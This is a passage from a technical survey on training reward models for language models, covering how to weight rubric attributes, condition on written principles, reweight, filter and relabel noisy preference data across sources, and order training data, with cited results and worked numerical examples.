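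$$r = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score for attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is how much it counts.

The weights can decide which response wins, and the developer has to choose them because the ratings don't show whether verbosity is good or bad. Suppose response A scores 4 for correctness and 4 for verbosity, and response B scores 3 and 1. If correctness has a weight of 1 and verbosity a weight of 0.2, A wins by 4.8 to 3.2. If the developer wants short answers and gives verbosity a weight of −0.5, B wins by 2.5 to 2.0.

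HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) compares a model that predicts all five HelpSteer2 attributes with one that predicts only helpfulness. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench (93.0% against 92.4%) and needs no weights to combine the attributes. This works because the annotators had already weighed the other attributes when they rated helpfulness. A developer who disagrees with their weighting would still want the separate outputs.

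*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) has five outputs, each trained to predict scores that two larger models gave for one part of a rubric. The final reward is their plain average. Here the outputs are linear and the network underneath is frozen, so the average of the five is itself a single linear output:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} v_k \cdot h = \left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} v_k\right)\cdot h$$

If the developer fits all five outputs by least squares on the same responses, averaging them gives exactly the same rewards as fitting one output to the average score. Keeping them separate still lets the developer inspect each output and change their weights in the average without retraining.

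Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that fixed weights also don't reflect how well a criterion distinguishes good responses from bad ones. A criterion that every response passes may carry many points but provides no information about which response is better. They use a statistical model from educational testing to infer a response's overall quality from which criteria it passes. With a 4-billion-parameter language model, this improved the average score across four sets of tasks by 1.7 points over a standard training method. However, the method assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, which is reasonable for a rubric about medical accuracy but not for a mixture in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

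### Combining ratings with comparisons

Wang and colleagues also tested how to use HelpSteer2's ratings and comparisons together. Each comparison records the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They tried three losses. For each loss, the table gives the size of the gradient at reward gaps $\Delta$ of 1 and 4 when annotators called the chosen response much better. The last two columns give RewardBench accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained either on comparisons alone or on helpfulness ratings and then comparisons.

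| Loss | Formula | Gradient, gap of 1 | Gradient, gap of 4 | Comparisons alone | Ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.27 | 0.02 | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | 0.88 | 0.27 | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.81 | 0.05 | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well above $m$. The scaled loss counts a strong preference as several labels, and it worked better here.

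Combining the two formats helped only slightly. The model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0%, and adding comparisons raised that by 0.7 points with the scaled loss and not at all with the other losses. The same annotators supplied both formats in one sitting, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the formats come from people with different standards.

In a mixture of datasets, the scaled loss would bring back the problem of annotators using rating scales differently. Suppose one vendor's annotators prefer A and call it much better, while an equal number of more hesitant annotators from another vendor prefer B and call it slightly better. The plain loss gives a gap of zero. The scaled loss counts the first vendor's labels three times, so 75% of the weight is on A and the gap is 1.10. Annotators who choose stronger labels would get more influence, whether or not their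 preferences are stronger.

### Merging models after training

A developer can also train a separate model on each standard and combine the models later. Wu and colleagues list several ways to do this, including voting, weighted sums, and a Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrange multiplier method maximises one reward while keeping another above a limit, and adjusts the weight between them automatically, so the developer chooses the limit instead of the weight.

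Averaging scores has the same problem as Zeng and colleagues' five separate models, because the scores can have very different spreads. On RewardBench, the final model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, whereas a model trained on helpfulness ratings mostly stays between 0 and 4.

Merging the models' weights produces a single model that costs no more to run than one of the originals. Wang and colleagues did something related with a method called ExPO. They took the model trained on ratings and the one they had trained further on comparisons, and continued in the same direction:

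$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{ratings}} + 1.52\,(\theta_{\text{comparisons}} - \theta_{\text{ratings}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights. A factor of 0.5 would average the two models and a factor of 1 would return the second, so 1.52 goes past the second by about half the distance between them. Accuracy rose from 93.7% to 94.1%, but the researchers tried 28 factors, so some of that gain could be luck. The second model had also started from the first, which makes their weights easier to combine than those of models trained separately. The result is weak evidence for merging models with conflicting standards, because averaging their weights would still produce a compromise between the standards, which may not be the one the developer wants.

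### The standard as text

A developer can describe the standard in the input instead of changing the network. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs from areas such as conversation, poetry, coding and maths. Each area has its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The table compares two versions of the 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data mixture with and without these prompts.

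| Test set | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness (base) | 73.3% | 75.1% | 1.8 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness (online) | 64.5% | 67.0% | 2.5 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 72.5% | 73.2% | 0.7 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% | 7.1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 69.2% | 75.8% | 6.5 |
| Steps in maths solutions | 72.1% | 77.2% | 5.1 |

The prompts helped on every test set, but they helped least on harmlessness, even though helpfulness and harmlessness are the standards that conflict most obviously. Reward models may already recognise HH-RLHF's provocation prompts, but that can't fully explain the result, because requests to summarise a post are just as easy to recognise and summaries gained the most.

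During reinforcement learning, the developer attaches the prompt for the relevant area before the reward model scores a response, but does not give that prompt to the chatbot. Choosing the prompt is easy for a maths problem, but a question about medication doses could fit either the helpfulness prompt or the harmlessness prompt.

### When the text is only a source tag

The improvement in InternLM2 shows that the reward model uses the prompts, but not that it follows them as instructions. It might use them only to identify which dataset a pair came from. If so, a meaningless code such as "source 4" could work just as well on familiar data, which would be useful to test.

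The two possibilities are hard to separate when each source has its own kind of question. Suppose every ordinary request in the training data has the instruction "prefer the helpful answer" and every dangerous one has "prefer the safe answer". One reward model might follow the instructions, while another might ignore them and recognise dangerous requests from their wording. Both fit the training data perfectly and get the same score on held-out pairs from the same sources. They differ only if the developer attaches "prefer the safe answer" to an ordinary request or "prefer the helpful answer" to a dangerous one, and the training data contains neither combination.

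Response style can create a similar shortcut. If one language model wrote all the responses in a dataset, the reward model can learn to associate that dataset's tag with small differences within that language model's style. It might then score another chatbot's responses oddly when they carry the same tag, even on familiar questions.

A tag that only adds a constant to the score has no effect in pairwise training, just as an annotator's offset has none. But a model trained on ratings can attribute a 10-point difference between sources to the tag, which is a mistake if the higher-rated source's responses really were better.

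The best protection is to label the same responses under several standards, so that the text of a response can't reveal which standard applies. If that's too expensive for a whole dataset, a small set labelled this way can still be used to test whether changing the instruction changes the preference.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark along these lines. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, and then four versions of the request, so that each response is right for one version and wrong for the other three. For example, one version asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignores the differences between the requests therefore gets exactly half of the pairs right, and picks the best of the four responses exactly a quarter of the time.

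Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best results were 70% on pairs and 49% for picking the best of four. So current reward models respond to stated preferences, even without special training, but they often fail to rank the requested style first.

### Rubrics the model hasn't seen

A reward model that follows instructions should work with rubrics it wasn't trained on. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles, such as favouring clear language without jargon. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. The model reads a principle, a prompt and several responses, writes its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses.

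| Model | Pair accuracy on new principles |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| After training with principles | 81.9% |
| The same, without written reasoning at test time | 73.9% |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| GPT-4.1, without extra training | 82.5% |

The trained model did much better on principles that weren't in its training data. But the version given no principles still got 67.4%, presumably because some responses are better under almost any standard. The principles therefore account for about 14.5 points of the final accuracy. Reasoning was also important, as in *R3* (2025), where removing the reasoning from the training data hurt performance more than removing the rubric.

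Four language models, including GPT-4.1, supplied the correct rankings, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that two people accepted. GPT-4.1's score therefore partly measures its agreement with itself. The training labels came from a similar process without the human check, so the new model may have learned how language models interpret principles, and the developer's own annotators may interpret them differently.

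*When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test with human labels, using school essays instead of chatbots. People scored each of 500 essays under all six rubrics, so a model can't tell from the essay which rubric applies. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on some rubrics and tested it on others. When the essays were also new, it chose the right level out of five 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the same model without this training. If the model had already seen the test essays with human scores under other rubrics, accuracy rose to 47.0%, though some of that increase may come from learning which essays were good overall. GPT-5 got 53.2% with no training on the task, so for new rubrics a more capable model may help more than extra labels under old ones.

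A model can also state a rule correctly but fail to apply it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which two systems both wrote the rule that a response must contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. The system that counted with a program chose the response with 16 in all six attempts, while the system that relied on reading chose the one with 13 every time.

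*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) tested this more directly by reversing the rubric. A response that meets a criterion should fail the opposite one, but the judge changed its verdict only 17% of the time for one set of responses and 32% for another. A classifier could also partly predict the verdicts from the rubric alone. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but the failure to change verdicts is harder to excuse. The judge was a small 2024 model that hadn't been trained as a reward model, and a language model wrote the reversed criteria, so the failure rate may be lower for current systems.

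### Choosing the rubric

A reward model may not be able to choose its own standard well. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that principles written by the models barely improved their judgments, whereas a filtered selection helped a lot. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, and that extra computation at test time didn't close the gap.

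Developers can use trusted labels to look for a suitable rubric. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) starts from preference pairs and has a language model propose criteria that explain the choices. It keeps the proposed criteria if a judge that follows them picks the same response as the annotator, and otherwise asks for a revision. It then removes criteria that add little to the rest. Giving the resulting rubric to 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges raised their accuracy on RewardBench 2 by about 6.5 points.

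This method could turn an undocumented labelling standard into text that the developer can read and edit. But rubrics from HelpSteer3's human labels and rubrics from UltraFeedback's AI labels led to similar average accuracy, so the method may mostly find criteria that nearly everyone shares. The rubrics could also include annotators' bad habits, such as a preference for long answers, as if they were part of the standard.

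Writing the rubric by hand doesn't avoid conflicts between standards either. Yu and colleagues used their reward model to train a chatbot with 2,000 prompts, no new preference labels, and a single written principle. They wanted the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, answer safe ones, and offer gentle alternatives when it refused. These goals can conflict, so they had to write into the principle which goal came first. In their tests on RM-Bench, another benchmark, principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked better than vaguer ones.

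## Weighting, filtering and relabelling the data

A developer who pools datasets without choosing weights is still weighting them, because each source in a plain mixture counts in proportion to its size. Of the 214,440 training pairs in the five datasets that Zeng and colleagues pooled, 43% are OpenAI's summary comparisons and only 8% are from WebGPT, so a plain mixture would give the summaries more than five times as much influence as WebGPT. Pairs that the model gets wrong also produce larger gradients, so a source with many hard or mislabelled pairs has more influence than its size suggests.

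Developers can replace these accidental weights with deliberate ones. They can also reverse labels they distrust or discard them, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero.

### Balancing the sources against each other

Zeng and colleagues' method, MORE (short for multi-objective reward learning), recalculates the weight of each source in every batch. A batch contains 16 pairs from each of the five datasets. For each dataset $i$, the method computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on the reward model's last layer. It then looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

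$$\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda}\;\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The whole model then trains on the batch with these weights. Using only the last layer keeps the calculation cheap.

The table shows what the rule does with two sources and a layer of two parameters.

| Gradient, source 1 | Gradient, source 2 | Weights from MORE | Combined gradient | With equal weights |
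|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.10 and 0.90 | (0.3, 0.9) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.25 and 0.75 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

In the first row, the source with the larger gradient gets less weight, and the update reduces both sources' losses at the same rate. In the second, the sources' gradients point in opposite directions and the layer doesn't change, whereas equal weights would favour source 1. In the third, the gradients point the same way, and MORE uses the smaller one. In every row, the combined gradient is shorter than with equal weights, so you would expect the trained model to give smaller reward gaps.

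Zeng and colleagues compared MORE with plain mixing on the five datasets. The accuracies below are averages over the datasets.

| Base model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, MORE | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 62.6% | 63.3% | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.056 | 0.050 |

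MORE hardly changed the average accuracy. It improved probability calibration at every model size, but by only 11% for the largest model, compared with 33% for the smallest. Accuracy on WebGPT, the one dataset that had clearly gained from pooling, fell by 1.7 points at 7B and 2.5 at 13B.

It's unclear how much of the improvement in calibration requires a method as elaborate as MORE. A developer can often improve calibration without changing pair accuracy by dividing every reward gap by a constant chosen on held-out pairs. Zeng and colleagues compared MORE with plain mixing and with separate models, but not with this simpler correction. Their experiment also doesn't test whether MORE corrects for differences in dataset size, because they had resampled each dataset to about 40,000 pairs.

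MORE's formula shortens the whole gradient, including the part that reflects preferences the datasets share, as the third row of the example shows. The paper describes it as reducing only the part specific to each dataset. The formula also doesn't account for the target standard, so it treats five datasets as equally important even if the developer cares about only one of them.

### Learning a weight for each pair

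A developer with a small trusted dataset can use it to set the weights. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) gives every training pair its own weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a target set.

A single training step shows the idea. Suppose the model moves against the weighted sum of the pairs' gradients, $\sum_i w_i g_i$, with step size $\eta$. The effect of pair $i$'s weight on the target loss $L'$ is approximately

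$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\; g_{\text{target}}\cdot g_i$$

If the target gradient is (1, 0), a pair with gradient (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with it, so giving that pair more weight lowers the target loss. A pair with gradient (−1, 3) has a dot product of −1 and should get less weight, even though its larger gradient would give it more influence in ordinary training.

A pair's value depends partly on what the model learns after training on it, so Driss and colleagues calculate the derivative through a longer stretch of training than one step, typically 5 to 10% of a run. They start with every weight at 1, train for one stretch, adjust the weights, and continue. They usually do about ten complete runs, resetting the model after each one but keeping the weights. Weights can fall to zero but not below it. Adjusting the weights after every step worked much worse, which may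 explain why some earlier attempts at reweighting failed.

In one experiment, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena. The target was a set of 6,796 science, maths and coding pairs, drawn from HelpSteer3's specialist annotators and from maths solutions checked for correctness. On another 6,796 pairs of the same kind, weighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557.

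A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693, so the ordinary model had learned almost nothing useful about STEM from Arena. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right choices was 0.52, and weighting raised this to 0.57. Loss depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as on which response scores higher, so some of the improvement could come from better-sized gaps instead of better choices. The weighted model also benefited from target pairs that the ordinary one never used, though Driss and colleagues found that using some of these pairs to set weights and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them.

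Keeping only the most useful pairs didn't work as well as weighting them. Driss and colleagues tried three established methods that estimate each pair's effect on the target loss and discard the lowest-scoring pairs. The best of these reached a loss of 0.619, against 0.578 for weighting in the same comparison. When the three methods kept only 10% of the pairs, their losses rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, which is worse than guessing. In the pairs kept by one of the methods, TracIn, annotators preferred the shorter response 81% of the time, compared with 40% in the full dataset. Driss and colleagues think this may have taught the model to use length as a shortcut, but they didn't test whether it caused the high losses.

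### Mixing human and synthetic labels

The same method can be used to decide how far to trust labels from an AI model. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judge the Arena pairs again, and it agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. They trained reward models on 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels on different pairs, or both. This time the target was 3,000 Arena votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts.

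Without weighting, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss on new expert prompts. Adding the Gemini labels raised the loss, although the mixture still did better than the Gemini labels alone. With weighting, the mixture gave the lowest loss of all. So the synthetic labels contained useful information, but the model benefited from it only when weighting reduced the influence of the less useful labels.

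This fits the earlier calculation about when outside labels help. Weighting each pair separately lets the developer use an outside source where it resembles the target and ignore it elsewhere, whereas a single weight for all the Gemini labels would count the good and bad ones equally.

Weighting also restored performance in almost all cases when the researchers added 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. The weights of the bot examples fell during training, although the method had no labels identifying them.

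### Overfitting and reuse

Learning 155,577 weights from 3,000 target pairs makes overfitting easy. With the expert target, the first few adjustments improved performance on new pairs, but later ones made it worse while the loss on the target set kept falling. Driss and colleagues use 100 further pairs to decide when to stop.

A version with fewer parameters predicts each pair's weight from the text of the prompt and the two responses. It has 4,609 parameters however large the dataset is, performed about as well as learning a separate weight for each pair, and can also weight pairs that weren't in the original data. The researchers learned the rule on about 50,000 pairs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and applied it to a mixture containing all the Arena votes. The rule improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer could do the compute-heavy calculation once on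 a small model.

The target can also be a ranking of language models instead of a set of preference pairs. In another experiment, the researchers chose weights so that the reward model's average scores would rank language models in the same order as Arena's voters did. Over nine tests on held-out language models, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weighting, 0.88 with weights that targeted the ordinary loss, and 0.95 with weights that targeted the ranking. Training the reward model directly on the ranking objective worked badly, so it was better to keep the Bradley-Terry loss for training and use the ranking only to choose the weights.

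All these tests measured performance on the kind of task the weights had targeted. A model weighted for STEM might have become worse at judging poems or medical advice, and the experiments don't show whether it did.

### What a positive weight can't repair

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a formula that makes the limits of weighting clearer. It concerns DPO, but the same calculation applies to a reward model. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels on a pair favour A. If those labels have weight $w_A$ and the labels for B have weight $w_B$, the reward gap becomes

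$$\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

If both kinds of label get the same weight, the size of that weight doesn't change the gap for this pair. It can still affect the model's predictions for other pairs, because all the pairs share the same network.

In the earlier example of two groups, the pooled labels favoured A only 40% of the time, although the target group chose A 60% of the time. To recover the target group's gap, the developer would have to weight each label for A 2.25 times as heavily as each label for B. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, learned weights can work in exactly this way to cancel the shift caused by label noise.

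However, if every label favours B, no positive weight will make the model prefer A. Driss and colleagues' theoretical examples also require some labels to be correct. In one, about half the source labels are correct, and the method succeeds by finding a large enough subset of those. If a source contradicts the target on every relevant pair, weighting can only reduce its influence. The developer has to reverse its labels to learn anything from them.

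### Filtering by agreement with a model

Many developers have no target set large enough to learn weights from, so they use a reward model to look for suspicious labels. In an early example, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order. It defined the preference strength of a pair as the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, averaged across the ten models.

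When a user asked for a singer's home address, the annotator chose a refusal over an answer that gave an address, and the strength was 9.16. For a request to plan a running routine, both responses just asked the user a question, and the strength was 0.003. The strength was negative for about 25% of the pairs, which means the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the annotator's label.

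The researchers tested how useful these labels were by splitting the data into tenths by strength and training a new model on each. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other tenths were useful, though the strongest wasn't the best. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of the 500 weakest validation pairs, 54% of pairs with strength near zero, and 96% of the 500 strongest.

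Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the weakest labels are mostly wrong. But the ten models learned from the same dataset, so a negative strength shows only that a label goes against the general pattern in that dataset. A model trained only on unusual labels will do badly on a test set of mostly usual ones, whether the unusual labels are careless or sincere. Anthropic's models likewise did badly when researchers trained them on helpfulness and tested them on harmlessness.

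In the earlier example where 80% of annotators prefer lists and 20% prefer paragraphs, paragraphs win 32% of the comparisons. Half of those labels are mistakes by people who prefer lists (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), and half are sincere choices by people who prefer paragraphs (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). If the pairs don't differ in any other way, a reward model will always score the list higher, and a filter that keeps only the labels matching the model's ranking will remove all 32%. Lists will then win every remaining comparison, as if everyone preferred them, so training on the filtered data will serve the minority less well and make the model's probabilities less calibrated.

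A gentler treatment is label smoothing, which treats a label as probably right instead of certainly right:

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in favour of the chosen response. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 1-\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the best gap is 2.20, and increasing it further raises the loss. The researchers tried smoothing the doubtful labels and also tried reversing them.

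Both treatments made training more stable, and GPT-4 judged the resulting chatbots much less harmful. The treated reward models were less accurate than the ordinary one on the original human labels, but more accurate overall on test sets that used GPT-4's labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say the ordinary model had overfitted to noise in the human labels. That may be right, but the same results would appear if the treatment had replaced some of the crowdworkers' preferences with GPT-4's.

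### Filtering with a better-trained model

The circularity is less severe if the model that checks the labels was trained on more trustworthy ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to reduce 40 million preference pairs to 26 million.

The researchers began with about a million preference pairs. Annotators checked some of these under a detailed protocol, using search engines to verify facts and running code to see if it worked. Language models labelled the rest, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. After each round, the researchers looked for the pairs that their current reward model got wrong and collected more pairs like them.

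The second stage had no human labelling. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model only on the human-checked pairs. Where they filtered by agreement, they kept a pair if its label matched the gold model's output and also matched the output of either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Label quality mattered more than quantity. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding filtered pairs improved on the initial model, but adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not.

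The researchers also tested one round of the first stage. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3. In a further test, the help annotators received made a large difference.

| What the annotators had | Improvement over the initial model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
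| The same, plus notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 points |
| The full protocol, including search engines and other tools | 3.2 points |

Human judgment by itself therefore added little. Most of the benefit came from a clearer labelling standard and the means to check facts. This result makes sense for maths, code and factual questions, where a label can be wrong. It is weaker evidence about matters of taste, where a more detailed protocol could produce agreement by specifying what annotators should prefer.

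Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6%. They had put all the pairs with original human labels into the much smaller first stage, so most of the reversed labels probably did not come from human annotators. The improvement therefore doesn't show that reversing people's labels is equally safe.

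### How filtering changes the mixture

Filtering can also change which tasks the data covers. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels in each of four open datasets used for DPO. They built a new mixture from these and a fifth dataset, which contains coding problems. They kept pairs if the prompt was well written, the reward model agreed with the label, and the chosen response scored above a threshold.

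The result was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and slightly better on average. But it made the trained language models worse at following instructions. On a benchmark of this skill, a Llama model's score fell from 80.4% to 79.4% and a Qwen model's from 78.0% to 77.3%. The filter also reduced the share of requests for information to 28.5%, from either 38% or 48.6% in TuluDPO. The paper gives both figures.

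A score threshold is a likely cause, because it compares responses to different prompts. *Poolwise* showed that a reward model's raw scores vary between prompts for reasons that have little to do with quality. If the model gives lower scores to factual answers than to maths solutions, the threshold will remove more of the factual answers. The prompt-quality filter could have had a similar effect.

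Djuhera and colleagues partly reversed the change by adding 17,000 maths and coding pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. Instruction-following scores rose to 81.1% for Llama and 79.9% for Qwen, both higher than with TuluDPO. A developer can avoid some of these repairs by comparing the mix of tasks before and after filtering.

### Reversing labels on purpose

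Movva and colleagues chose which labels to reverse by subject instead of by how much they differed from a model's predictions. They had already found, using their method, that Arena's voters strongly disliked refusals, even when the alternative was harmful. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the refusal feature appeared and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked ones.

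They then trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on the original and altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2. On its safety questions, the model trained on the original votes got 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to score unsafe responses above safe ones. Reversing 1,000 labels raised the safety score to 46.2%. The scores for other abilities, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

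Reversing a label has a larger effect than deleting it. Suppose refusals win 20 out of 100 similar comparisons, which gives them a reward gap of −1.39. If the developer deletes 50 of the labels against refusals, refusals win 20 out of 50 and the gap is still negative, at −0.41. If the developer reverses those 50 labels, refusals win 70 out of 100 and the gap becomes 0.85. Comparing the two methods on Arena would be useful, because deletion doesn't attribute to voters a preference they never expressed.

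A score of 46.2% is still poor, since Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model got 96.7% on the same questions. Movva and colleagues' result is better read as evidence that a small number of labels can do a lot of damage, and that a developer can undo part of it with little effort. The developer would also need to test the reward model on requests that only sound dangerous, since a reward model can improve its score on harmful requests by favouring every refusal.

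The same reversals change the results when Arena's votes are used to evaluate models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard's Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess, with these reversals, 16 of 30 language models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Whose standard replaces the original

An Arena voter who asked for explicit fiction and rejected a refusal may have been expressing a real preference. Reversing the vote makes the reward model safer by the developer's standard but misrepresents the voter. Movva and colleagues at least named the preference they wanted to remove, so anyone who disagrees can see which labels they changed and why.

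The other methods involve a similar choice, but it is less visible. Learned weights favour the preferences of the people who labelled the target set, including any bias towards long answers. Filtering favours the preferences of the trusted model, and human checking favours those of whoever wrote the protocol. MORE has no target set, but it slows learning where the sources conflict, so a preference found in only one source may have less effect. With any of these methods, a sincere minority preference can look like a mistake. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the harm can accumulate. Someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a chatbot that is wrong for them in all three ways.

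*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the same kind of filter but keeps the labels that would usually be discarded as errors. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it starts with a general reward model and keeps only the minority's labels that differ from that model's predictions, treating them as the most informative. A third to a half of the data remains.

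The reverse filter can work poorly on questions where the minority and the majority agree, such as whether a sum is correct. On these questions, the only minority labels that contradict a good general model are mistakes, so the filter would keep the mistakes and discard the correct labels. The method also weights the remaining pairs, which may limit the damage.

A safer test of a label's quality is whether the annotator would give it again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests excluding annotators whose answers are inconsistent, or giving their labels less weight, but warns that exclusion may also discard valid information. Consistency is a better criterion than agreement with a model because an annotator who reliably prefers paragraphs will pass. However, the paper also suggests giving less weight to pairs on which different annotators disagree, which would again discount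 genuine differences in preference.

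## The order in which datasets are used

Like weights and filters, the order of training can determine how much each label counts, because a reward model is usually trained on each pair only once or a few times, and later labels can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones.

Suppose a model keeps a single estimate of how often annotators prefer the longer response, and each label moves the estimate 2% of the way towards that label's value. There are 1,000 labels from an outside source and 100 from the target annotators. The table shows how much of the final estimate comes from the target labels.

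| Order | Constant step size | Step size that shrinks steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels first | 0% | 0% |
| All labels shuffled | 9% | 9% |
| Target labels last | 87% | 9% |

With a constant step size, putting the target labels last gives them almost ten times as much influence as shuffling does. But developers commonly shrink the step size during a training run, so labels at the very end hardly change the estimate. Fine-tuning on the target labels in a separate run avoids this problem because the step size starts out large again.

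In a neural network, early data also shapes the features that the model uses to process all later data. Later training can then damage skills that the new data doesn't exercise, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned harmlessness first and then forgot it while training on helpfulness could end up doing worse than chance on harmlessness, as Anthropic's models trained only on helpfulness did.

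Developers can order data from broad data to the target data, from easy pairs to hard ones, or from noisy labels to clean ones. The last two orders often conflict, because annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, checked this on OpenAI's summary comparisons, for which annotators had recorded their confidence. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the annotators' choices less often when they had been less confident. So a developer who sorts pairs from easy to hard will usually finish with the noisiest labels.

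### Broad data before target data

Askell, Bai and colleagues described preference model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They first trained reward models on comparisons from public websites, such as Stack Exchange answers with different numbers of votes, and then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of human preferences. They wanted to need fewer human labels, and the first stage did help when labels were scarce. Teaching the model only to tell good text from bad prepared it better than teaching it to rank pairs, perhaps because the model then had less to unlearn.

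Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, replaced the votes with a task that needs no preference labels. Their method, POLAR, gives the opening of a text to two language models. One model continues it twice, producing $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the other continues it once, producing $B$. The reward model reads $A_1$ as a reference and learns to score $A_2$ above $B$:

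$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(A_2 \mid A_1) - r(B \mid A_1)\big)$$

The reward model therefore learns to detect whether two texts came from the same writer. Dou and colleagues used 184 language models and 3.6 trillion tokens for this stage. They then fine-tuned on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The best response became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst.

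To test the first stage, pretraining, they trained other reward models on the human rankings alone and used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with the larger reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, raised the average to 63.2 when the reward model had been pretrained and 60.8 when it had not. The reward models without pretraining were still competitive at predicting human preferences, so a developer who checked only pair accuracy could have missed most of the benefit of pretraining.

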